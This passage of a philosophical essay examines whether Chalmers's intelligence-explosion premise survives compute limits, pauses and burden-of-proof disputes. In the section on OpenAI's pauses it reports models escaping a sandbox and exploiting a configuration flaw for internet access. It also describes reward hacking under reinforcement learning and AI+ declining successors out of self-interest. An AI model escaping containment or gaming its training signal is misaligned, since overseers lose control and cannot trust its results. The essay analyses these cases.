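### Evidence from AI companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship at AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

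From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking can replace compute, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, that r is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, thinking and compute are complements, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

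Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first used labour and raw compute as inputs and estimated σ at 2.58, so compute would not be a bottleneck. The second replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more large experiments.

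The two versions differ because they measure the price of the same spending differently. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute while its price was falling, which suggests they were using it in place of labour. But the largest models were growing so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

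Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. The first estimate is less stable than they suggest. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

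Whitfill and Wu's two versions also lead to different classifications of the objection. If raw compute is what matters, the ceiling in the formula rises in proportion to K, so a company with ten times the compute would have a ceiling of 320 instead of 32. The ceiling stops progress only while the supply of chips stays fixed. A critic who relies on it is therefore predicting a chip shortage, which would be a defeater if it lasted.

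If progress depends on large experiments, more chips might not help at all. Suppose a company doubles its compute and divides it as before. The compute for experiments doubles, but so does the size of its largest model, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Better algorithms don't help either, since they make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. The company could avoid this by no longer enlarging its models, or by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If it could do neither without giving up progress, the limit would come from the nature of the research, and the objection would amount to denying a capacity.

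Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict what works at the largest scales. Small experiments may reveal little about this, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, and more research might improve the predictions.

Even the pessimistic answer wouldn't settle premise 3. In the growth equation, if research effort stops increasing, each doubling of software takes 2^β times as long as the last. With β at 0.3 and a first doubling that takes one month, 20 doublings would take about 23 years and 40 would take almost 1,500. A limit on compute could therefore rule out an explosion but still allow AI++ within decades, if AI++ is few enough doublings away.

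### Work that takes one step at a time

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that even with enough chips for every experiment, progress might still be slow because researchers can't do everything at once. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they would have to find the improvements, make them and test them, probably in several rounds.

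The usual growth models ignore this. They allow each extra researcher to contribute less than the one before, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide the work and combine the results. An example of this technology is the software Anthropic developed to coordinate teams of AI agents.

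AI research has two obstacles of this kind. First, many calculations depend on the results of earlier ones, so adding chips lets more experiments run at once but doesn't shorten each one unless the chips are faster. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because a new copy can start with everything the others know, but copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

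Chan and colleagues think training is the most important process of this sort, since a run can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting over, and more efficient training would reach a given level sooner. But Chan and colleagues don't know how far these methods can go.

In Trammell's model, what happens after AI takes over the research depends on how quickly the tools for dividing work improve. If they keep up with the number of researchers, the model behaves like the usual ones. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

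In all these cases, the researchers have as many chips as they can use, and the order in which the work has to happen is what holds them back. The objection is then that the machines can't improve as fast as someone has claimed. That claim is usually that progress will accelerate, but steady growth is enough for premise 3 if each step is quick. Slow steps could be a problem. If each generation brought a 10% gain and needed two years of work that nobody could divide, a hundredfold rise would take 98 years, which is hard to describe as "within decades".

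Trammell doesn't think these constraints will necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion, but he thinks almost nobody has studied them. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing at what team size extra agents stop helping.

### One shortage, two meanings of capacity

Suppose AI₁ needs ten million chips to develop AI₂ but has only one million. Whether AI₁ has the capacity to create AI₂ depends on whether we hold its number of chips fixed.

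If capacity means what a system can do with the hardware it has, AI₁ lacks the capacity, and the shortage refutes the argument for premise 3 because its inductive step fails. If capacity means what a system would do in favourable circumstances, AI₁ has it, as long as factories could supply the other nine million chips in a reasonable time. If the factories could supply them but never do, the shortage is a defeater, and premise 3 still stands.

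Chalmers's definition requires the second meaning, because it mentions reasonably favourable circumstances. But recent work on intelligence explosions mostly uses the first. Whitfill and Wu hold everything fixed except the quality of the algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as training compute. This is reasonable, because they want to know whether AI could improve very quickly before anyone had time to build new factories. Their results are easy to misapply, though. A finding that software can't take off on existing chips would refute a prediction about the next year or two, but it would be weak evidence about what AI+ could do in thirty years with new chips, which counts under Chalmers's definition.

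The word "reasonably" creates a separate difficulty for the second meaning. An ordinary person could lift a car on a small asteroid, but we don't conclude that she has the capacity to lift cars, because those circumstances are too favourable to count.

### Tests for borderline cases

One way to classify a hardware limit is to ask whether ordinary supply would remove it, assuming that the builders can pay the usual price, nobody interferes with them, and suppliers have as long as the premise allows (centuries for premise 1, decades for premises 2 and 3). If it would, the limit is at most a defeater. A lack of power stations is such a limit, and so is a lack of money, if a rich economy could pay the cost. Ordinary supply cannot change the size of an atom. It also cannot shorten a chain of calculations that have to happen in order, because money only buys more chains.

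This test works well for most cases, but the amount of hardware needed matters. Suppose each generation of AI needs 10% more hardware than the last. After 49 generations, the machines will need about 107 times as much as at the start, which manufacturers might well supply over a few decades. If each generation instead needs twice as much as the last, the machines will need about 560 trillion times as much. In both cases the machines might at some point be short of a few million chips, and the two shortages would look the same at the time. But getting those chips would have let the machines continue only in the first case.

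That suggests testing instead whether the limit follows from the growth process itself. A colony of bacteria that doubles every hour needs almost 17 million times as much food after a day. Its own growth will make it starve, however large the food supply. By this test, Chalmers was too quick to list nature's exhausted feedback loops as examples of situational defeaters. If a loop always consumes resources faster than anyone could provide them, it can't sustain itself even in good conditions.

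But the test gives wrong answers when used alone. A war that broke out because one country feared another's AI would also result from the growth process, yet it would still be a defeater, since the machines could have kept improving in peacetime. The process can also produce its own supplies. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute, and Chalmers expects AI+ to find new sources of energy. So the test is best for explaining why a supply fell short. The classification depends on whether demand exceeds what suppliers could provide in the time allowed.

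Whether a hardware limit is a defeater or makes the premise false does not depend on whether the limit was foreseeable when the premise was asserted, because foreseeability does not change what machines can do. It may seem unfair for Chalmers to treat a lack of electricity as an outside event if he knew in 2010 that computers need it. But he also foresaw nuclear war, which is his standard example of a defeater. And a law of physics that nobody had discovered in 2010 would make his premise false just as surely as one that everybody knew. Foreseeability may affect how much blame a forecaster deserves, and perhaps who has to prove a borderline case.

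Chalmers wrote that foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of AI+. We can take those supplies as his idea of normal circumstances, which helps clarify what "reasonably favourable" meant. If the supplies were enough but a government cut them off, he could fairly call that a defeater. But if AI+ needed a thousand times more energy than anyone in 2010 could have expected to be available, and had no way to produce it, he would have been wrong about the capacity.

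The need for near-frontier experiments is the hardest case to decide, because the answer depends on facts that outsiders don't have. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, more chips would end a shortage of compute. If they don't, and companies must keep enlarging their models to make progress, buying chips will never produce enough experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far compute limits their progress, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Without figures like these, a critic who predicts that AI will run out of compute can't tell whether she is denying premise 3 or proposing a defeater.

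## Catastrophes, bans and refusals to build

A war, a worldwide ban or a general loss of interest is much easier to classify than a shortage of compute, because someone can predict any of them and still accept everything Chalmers claims about what engineers and machines can do.

### War, prohibition and disinclination

Besides war, Chalmers mentions "gray goo", a runaway accident with nanotechnology, as a disaster that could stop work on AI. He classes both disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means as motivational defeaters.

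A ban fits the motivational label less neatly than a loss of interest does. If the police close a laboratory, its engineers may still want to continue, so for them the ban is a bad circumstance. It is a matter of motivation only for the people who imposed it, or for humanity as a whole. The choice of label doesn't affect the argument, because a ban is a defeater either way.

How far the ban reaches matters more. When Chalmers discussed the singularity at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A ban that only moved the work abroad would stop American engineers from using their abilities, but it could not explain a world without AI. To explain that, an obstacle has to stop everyone who would otherwise have succeeded.

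Machines could enforce a ban too. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", which Awret describes as a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers. It would block a singularity permanently, or delay it until people knew how to bring it about safely. The nanny would itself be AI+, so it could exist only after the developments predicted by the first two premises had happened, and it would be a defeater for the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers replies that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary AI would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. He questions whether anyone could build the nanny in time, but does not dispute that a working one would be a defeater.

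### A catastrophe that we should expect

The definition of a defeater includes no probability, so a forecaster cannot assume that defeaters are rare enough to ignore. Chalmers writes that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude disasters or refusals to build, and that any argument about how likely they are must rest on other grounds.

Jesse Prinz argued in the symposium that we should expect a catastrophe. He built on the simulation argument from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), which concludes that at least one of three claims is true: our species will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own past, or we almost certainly live in a simulation.

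Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would then have created many more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. He concluded that our creators would probably destroy us before we built AI++ and became a threat to them.

Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but finds gaps in Prinz's use of it. He thinks superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once, most of them unobserved, as scientists now leave a program running overnight and read the statistics in the morning. An unobserved simulation is less dangerous to its creators, who might also find ways to stop anything from leaking out of it. If we live in an unobserved simulation, our creators are no threat to us.

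Chalmers did not need this reply to defend his argument. Even if Prinz is right that there is a 99% chance that our creators will end our world before anyone builds AI++, all three premises could still be true, as could the conclusion that there will be AI++ absent defeaters. Prinz's reasoning even seems to assume that we could build AI++, since our creators would otherwise have little reason to fear us.

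Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence (AI++) absent defeaters, so he concedes that his argument alone gives us no reason to expect it. We also need to know how likely defeaters are. If the argument is sound and there is a 99% chance of a catastrophe that prevents AI++, the chance of AI++ is 1%. Someone who accepts every premise but expects such a catastrophe could therefore make the same plans as someone who rejects every premise.

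Replying to two contributors who thought other topics more important, Chalmers wrote that a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. But deriving even that 1% from his three premises requires an estimate of how likely the defeaters are.

### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

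OpenAI was training again by 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

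Meanwhile, OpenAI had cut its training environments off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI said it had fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Neither pause counts against the claim that OpenAI could build more intelligent systems. The company had essentially the same engineers, chips and methods on 30 September as on 1 October, when it went back to work. IT之家 reports that it has since built a "control room" that can stop its research models within 35 seconds of an order. After such an order, the company would still have everything it needs to start again.

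OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*. The postponement was not a defeater in Chalmers's sense, because a defeater prevents the creation of an intelligent system and OpenAI had already created this one.

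Pauses matter much more if we drop the words "absent defeaters" from premise 3. The premise would then claim that AI++ will come within decades of AI+ whatever anyone decides. A hundred-year moratorium would make that false, even if engineers could have built AI++ the whole time. With those words included, the moratorium would not count against the premise.

An 11-day pause would make little difference to either version. If each generation of AI takes three months and brings a 10% gain, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, or about 12 years. Pausing for 11 days in each generation would add a year and a half. To stretch the process to 49 years, the builders would have to pause for nine months after every three months of work. But one long pause could disprove a prediction that AI++ will arrive within a year of AI+.

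The pauses also show why we shouldn't read the clause too literally. If premise 1 exempted every history that contains a defeater, 11 lost days in 2026 would excuse a failure to build AI by 2300. It makes more sense for a defeater to excuse only the delay it causes. A pause at one company may cause no delay if another company builds AI first.

### AI+ that does not want successors

Chalmers thinks AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they were intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests. He counts both as motivational defeaters, since the systems could build something better if they wanted to.

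It is easiest to accept that a machine could build a successor but refuses to when the machine has worked out its own interests, like an employee who could train her replacement but prefers to keep her job. If the designers built in the aversion, it is less clear what the machine would do "if sufficiently motivated", because somebody would have to change its design to motivate it, and that might change its abilities too.

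Suppose one company trains its AI+ to refuse every request to design an AI, while another removes everything about AI design from the training data. The first machine has the capacity to design an AI but doesn't use it. The second may lack the capacity, because it would fail if it tried, at least until it had learned the subject for itself. The definition treats the machines differently, even though the companies had the same purpose and an outsider would see the same result.

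Even the ignorant machine does not refute premise 3, because Chalmers needs only some class of AI+ systems that people can create and that can create better ones. The company could have built such a system by leaving the data in, so the defeater in this case is its decision to leave the data out.

Some AI+ systems might have no goals. Chalmers describes a system that answers questions or carries out set tasks but wants nothing for itself, and he admits that talk of machines having values may be a sort of anthropomorphism. The motivation to design a successor then has to come from the users, and their disinclination is the defeater if they never ask for one.

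### Restraint that grows with capability

On 18 November OpenAI published a safety policy. The company wrote that because its models are improving so quickly, its ability to understand, align and safeguard them must always stay ahead of their capabilities. It accepted that this would slow its releases, IT之家 reports. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

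Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Exame. Employees said the next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither had announced a general halt, though Anthropic said it had postponed one stage of training to strengthen safety.

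If each more capable model takes longer to bring under control, improvement slows itself down. Suppose the builders pause for 11 days in the first generation and the pause grows by a fixed percentage in each later one. The table shows how long a hundredfold rise in capability would take if each generation still needs three months of work and brings a 10% gain. The growth rates are invented for illustration.

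| Growth of the pause per generation | Total time paused | Time for the whole rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 14 years |
| 5% | 6 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 32 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 1,140 years | 1,150 years |

In the last row AI++ takes more than a thousand years, but under Chalmers's definition this does not make premise 3 false, because the builders could have finished in 12 years and chose to wait. This is odd, because the delay grows as regularly as it would with diminishing returns, and a forecaster should take it just as seriously. The two cases still differ, because a reckless builder could skip the pauses, but recklessness would not help a builder whose improvements kept getting smaller.

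The classification changes if a system must be under control to become more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving higher scores for certain results. As Exame explains, if the score doesn't capture what the researchers want, a model can score well without behaving as they intended. Suppose more intelligent models became so good at earning scores in unintended ways that training no longer taught them anything else. A reckless builder would then get high scores but not AI++. The lack of control would be a missing capacity, and if nobody could remedy it within decades, premise 3 would be false.

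### Disasters caused by AI

Chalmers also allows that artificial systems might cause a disaster that ends technological progress. Suppose an AI+ starts a war that destroys the chip factories and the machine itself. The war is a situational defeater, even though the machine caused it, because the machine could have built a successor in reasonably favourable circumstances.

In a footnote, Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet. Its second goal is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one of them succeeds. A defeater is an obstacle to building intelligent machines, whether it is good or bad, so the planet's destruction is a defeater if it happens before there is AI++. If AI++ comes first and then destroys the planet, the destruction is not a defeater, because Chalmers's conclusion has already come true.

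The definition of a defeater has its strangest consequence if every possible AI+ would cause a disaster before it could build anything much better, whatever its values and however careful its makers. Premise 3 would then be only vacuously true, because every history with an AI+ would also contain a defeater.

Circumstances that could never occur once an AI+ exists are not "reasonably" favourable, so a disaster that no AI+ could avoid would show that the capacity was missing. A disaster is still a defeater if different values or better precautions would have prevented it. The disaster Prinz expects is also a defeater, because our creators could choose to leave us alone.

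## How the sorting shifts the burden of proof

Anyone who makes a claim normally has the burden of proof, which is the duty to support it, and others may decline to accept the claim until that person does so. Two people can agree about chips, wars and research productivity and still disagree about who has to produce evidence. People who call an obstacle a defeater often place the burden on the critic without meaning to.

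### What Chalmers asks of each side

According to Chalmers, opponents of an intelligence explosion need to say whether they think the case for it fails because of a structural obstacle (and which one), a correlation obstacle, a situational defeater or a motivational defeater. He says proponents need to argue that none of these will arise.

A proponent has to argue against everything on the list, including wars and bans, while an opponent only has to say where the problem lies. This is fair because the claim there is that an intelligence explosion *will* happen, and any obstacle could make that false.

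The three-premise argument has a weaker conclusion. Someone who asserts only that there will be AI++ absent defeaters doesn't need to say anything about the risk of war. But people can easily slide from this claim to the stronger one. Suppose a critic says that a war might stop the research. The proponent correctly replies that a war would be a defeater, that his argument allows for defeaters, and that she hasn't shown that a war will happen. But if he then predicts superintelligence, he is assuming there will be no war, and he has made her responsible for showing that there will be one.

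Chalmers mostly avoids this mistake, since he concludes only that we should take the singularity seriously. He offers little to show that there won't be defeaters. He doubts that legal, financial or military measures could hold AI back indefinitely. He also considers the suggestion that a singularity would be inevitable if even one AI+ greatly valued creating better successors. He thinks this may be correct if that system is the first AI+, but if others already exist, they might control it and block the path to AI++.

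In his 2012 reply, Chalmers expects more of his critics. He counts seven wholehearted sceptics among the symposium's contributors and says that only three (Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky) engaged with his arguments in detail. He often answers an objection by saying that the critic gives no reason to deny a premise. That is a good answer where he has already supported the premise well, but it is less convincing for the proportionality thesis, which he defended in 2010 with a few short remarks.

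Qualifying a claim makes it easier to defend, but also less informative. The economist Robin Hanson complained in the symposium that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because cultural development and rising IQ scores would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence. Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, far short of AI++. His deadline therefore gives the conclusion some content, but the qualifier "absent defeaters" makes it less informative, increasingly so as people add obstacles to the list of defeaters.

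### Ordinary premises, assumptions and exceptions

Lawyers have had to work out detailed rules about who must prove what. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, turned some of these rules into a mathematical model, which they also built as a computer program. They named it after an ancient Greek sceptic who emphasised plausible reasoning. Most earlier models in AI checked whether a conclusion followed from a fixed set of statements. In Carneades, it also matters what has happened in the discussion so far, such as whether anyone has questioned a statement. The model has three types of premise:

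- *Ordinary premise.* The person making the argument must support it, even if nobody has challenged it.
- *Assumption.* Everyone grants it until somebody questions it. The person making the argument must then support it.
- *Exception.* This is a condition that would defeat the argument. The argument stands unless someone on the other side produces evidence that the condition holds.

In a lawsuit over a contract, for example, the claimant must give evidence of an offer and an acceptance, which are ordinary premises. The court can assume the legal rule he relies on is valid until the defendant questions it. If the defendant says she was insane when she accepted the offer, she is claiming an exception and must produce evidence of it. The claimant doesn't have to first prove that she was sane.

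Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to offer evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a manslaughter trial, the prosecution must produce evidence that the accused killed someone and intended to. Self-defence is an exception, so the defence must produce evidence for it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was *not* self-defence. Under Dutch and Italian contract law, by contrast, a defendant who claims insanity has both burdens, and so loses on that claim if the evidence is balanced. Gordon and colleagues show how much such differences matter with the example of O. J. Simpson, who won his criminal trial for murder but lost a civil case about the same killing.

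Gordon and colleagues regard the choice of premise type as a question of policy, and they recommend giving the burden of production to whoever has better access to the evidence. For example, someone who cites an expert must show that she is an expert in the subject and that she made the claim attributed to her. But a critic who says the expert is unreliable must show it, because finding one case of unreliability is easier than proving there has never been one.

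The best reason for treating defeaters as exceptions is that a proponent can't rule out every possible war, plague, ban and change of heart, whereas a critic needs evidence of only one. This reason is weaker for an obstacle that everybody can already see, such as the need for electricity, because the proponent can address it directly.

### A compute shortage under each rule

Suppose a proponent predicts that AI++ will arrive within decades of AI+, and a critic thinks there won't be enough compute. Which of them has to produce evidence depends on whether we treat a compute shortage as a defeater or as a reason to deny a premise.

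If "there will be enough compute" is an ordinary premise, the proponent must support it from the start, for example by comparing projections of chip production and electricity supply with what each generation of AI is likely to need. Without such support, his argument fails, even if the critic never mentions compute.

If the singularity argument assumes there will be enough compute, its proponent can leave compute out of his opening case. But a critic can then ask, without offering any figures, whether there will be enough, and he has to produce the projections.

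If "there will be a shortage" is an exception, she has to produce evidence for it, not just ask about it. One example is Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which suggested that extra thinking adds little or nothing unless a company can also run more large experiments. The table shows whether the prediction still stands at each stage of the discussion.

| Stage of the discussion | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
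|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has mentioned compute | Fails | Stands | Stands |
| The critic asks about it, but nobody produces evidence | Fails | Fails | Stands |
| The critic produces evidence of a shortage, and the proponent produces none | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If a compute shortage would show that AI+ lacked the capacity to build AI++, then having enough compute is part of what the proponent claims in premise 3, and it is natural to treat it as an ordinary premise that the proponent must support. If a shortage would be a defeater, people tend to treat it as an exception, which the critic must give evidence for. The classification of resource limits therefore matters a good deal for the burden of proof, though Chalmers thought it would matter little for his purposes.

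Chalmers himself treated energy roughly as an assumption, since he raised the question of supply and then answered it in a sentence or two.

The sorting shouldn't settle who has to produce evidence, though, because that depends partly on who can get it. Shortages are sorted by what machines could do with ordinary supplies, not by who has access to the evidence. AI companies know how they divide their compute and how well small experiments have predicted large ones, and outsiders mostly don't. So a proponent who works at one of these companies should produce that evidence even if a shortage would only be a defeater. Neither side has such an advantage with evidence about war.

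The burden of persuasion matters too, because the evidence about compute is mixed. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite conclusions. If they were the only evidence and equally good, the proponent would lose under the rule for self-defence, because he hasn't shown that there will be enough compute. But under the Dutch rule for insanity, the critic would lose, because she hasn't shown that there won't be.

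### Extraordinary claims

Courts need a verdict, but people discussing the future of AI can estimate how probable a claim is. Thorstad uses probability to put the burden back on proponents. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim. For example, in one model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

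Thorstad writes that proponents must give "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, and that until they do, we should give it a low probability. It isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible, that our evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. On this view, a critic doesn't have to show that any particular obstacle will occur, or even sort the obstacles. Thorstad lists shortages of energy and capital alongside diminishing returns because they all make sustained growth less likely.

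By "extraordinary", Thorstad means that a claim has a low prior probability, which is its probability before we consider the evidence for it. We can work out how strong the evidence must be with a standard formula:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. To bring a claim with a prior probability of 1% up to 50%, we need evidence with a ratio of 99. If the prior is 20%, a ratio of 4 is enough, so proponents have a much lighter burden.

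The prior depends on how we describe the claim, as Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, pointed out in August 2021. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was defending the claim that AI would probably transform the world this century. He thought that people who find such a claim too wild usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. He compares several:

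- *The most important century.* Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky put the chance for this century at 15–30%.
- *Attempts so far.* A report for Open Philanthropy used little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Its best guess was a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5–35%.
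- *Economic growth.* The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes growth of 30% a year look absurd. Over all of history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one extrapolation of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

The figure from past attempts also depends on when we start counting. The simplest formula for this kind of problem comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). If people began trying to build AGI in 1956, they had failed for 65 years by 2021, and the formula gives a 54% chance (79/145) of success by 2100. If they began with civilisation 10,000 years ago, it gives less than 1%. The report's method was more cautious than Laplace's and also counted effort in researchers' time and computing power. This makes the starting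 date less important, because much of that effort is still to come.

Karnofsky's reply works well against people who reject the whole subject as too wild. It is less effective against Thorstad, who is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast they will improve afterwards. Karnofsky's first two priors don't address the speed of improvement. Economic history concerns growth, but economic output is not intelligence, and Karnofsky himself warns against relying too heavily on the extrapolation.

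Still, he is right that an event can seem wild because of how it is described. "AI software will become a thousand times more efficient" sounds extraordinary. "AI software will double in efficiency ten more times" sounds much less so, but ten doublings are a thousandfold increase, so the two claims must be equally probable. Anyone who calls the increase extraordinary or ordinary should therefore say what they are comparing it with.

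Since Thorstad's article appeared in May 2024, more evidence has emerged, including the mathematical proofs of 2026 and the speed-up that METR's researchers estimated at Anthropic. Suppose a speed-up like this is three times as likely if sustained growth lies ahead as it is if progress is about to level off. The ratio can't be very large, because progress might well speed up at first in both cases. Someone who began with a 1% prior for sustained growth should now be at about 3%, and someone who began with 20% should be at about 43%. Both should take the evidence seriously, but the first can still reasonably say that proponents need much more of it.

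Prakken and Sartor also describe a *tactical* burden, which falls on whoever would probably lose if nobody produced more evidence. It can shift back and forth many times during a trial. Since 2024, it has shifted to the sceptics on whether machines can surpass people at difficult intellectual work. I think it is still on the proponents on whether growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, because the estimates of returns to software research fall on both sides of the threshold.

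Premise 3 requires only steady growth, so it is easier to defend than the claim Thorstad attacks. It is still a strong claim, and Chalmers needs to give good evidence for it.

### One forecast, three credences

Suppose a forecaster accepts Chalmers's argument but sees three possible obstacles. She thinks there is a 40% chance that diminishing returns will stop progress before AI++, a 25% chance that a hardware ceiling will, and a 30% chance that a war or ban will. She also thinks the three are independent. AI++ arrives only if none of them happens, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 31.5%.

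She can report a very different figure for AI++ *absent defeaters*, depending on what she counts as a defeater:

| What counts as a defeater | Chance of no defeater | Chance of AI++ absent defeaters | Chance of AI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or ban | 70% | 45% | 31.5% |
| War or ban, and hardware ceiling | 52.5% | 60% | 31.5% |
| All three | 31.5% | 100% | 31.5% |

In each row, the fourth column is the product of the second and third. Moving an obstacle into the list of defeaters raises her confidence in the qualified conclusion and lowers the chance that its condition holds by the same factor, so her forecast doesn't change. In the last row, she is certain of the conclusion only because she has excluded everything that could make it false. Chalmers's narrow definition of defeaters rules this out, but it doesn't settle whether a hardware ceiling counts as one.

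The burden of proof also changes from row to row. In the first row, a proponent who wants to defend the qualified conclusion has to deal with both diminishing returns and hardware. In the second, he can leave hardware to the critic. But to convince anyone that AI++ is coming, he has to deal with all three obstacles, whichever row he chooses.

The obstacles may not be independent, because governments would be more likely to ban AI if it were improving quickly. Suppose the chance of a war or ban is 50% if neither diminishing returns nor hardware would stop progress, and about 14% otherwise, so that it is still 30% overall. The forecast for AI++ falls to 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5%. Dividing by 70% gives the chance of AI++ if there is no war or ban, which is now 32% instead of 45%, because the absence of a ban is a sign that AI wasn't improving quickly. The chance that the builders *could* reach AI++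 if nobody interfered is still 45%, and this is closer to what Chalmers means, since his premises are about capacities. So "the probability absent defeaters" could mean either 32% or 45%.

When someone gives a probability that assumes no defeaters, the unconditional probability is also worth asking for. Two people who agree about everything else may say 45% and 60% because they define defeaters differently. Two others may both say 60% but have unconditional forecasts of 57% and 12%, because one thinks there is a 5% chance of a defeater and the other thinks there is an 80% chance.

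This applies to recent predictions too. Lifland and his colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who wants to know what to expect that year also needs to know how likely such a slowdown is.

But the unconditional figure can't replace the conditional one. A government deciding whether to ban advanced AI shouldn't rely on the 31.5%, because that figure already includes the chance that the government will impose a ban. If it did nothing because AI++ seemed unlikely, it would remove one of the reasons AI++ was unlikely.

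## Assumptions the premises leave unstated

Nobody can ask for evidence for a claim that nobody has noticed. Premise 3 of the singularity argument is a single sentence: "If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters)." Anyone who uses it to predict superintelligence also relies on at least four claims that do not appear in it:

- *A common measure.* Some scale of intelligence covers people and every machine in the chain, and it shows how far apart they are as well as which is ahead.
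- *Proportionality.* A more intelligent machine is better, by at least the same proportion, at designing intelligent machines.
- *Resources.* The supply of chips, energy and money keeps pace with what each generation needs.
- *A willing builder.* At every step, somebody who can build the next machine wants to.

Chalmers discusses all four assumptions in his 2010 paper, but the numbered argument doesn't state them explicitly. The terms AI+ and AI++ presuppose the measure, and the clause "absent defeaters" covers willingness and some shortages, but nothing in the premise's wording suggests proportionality.

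### The choice of scale

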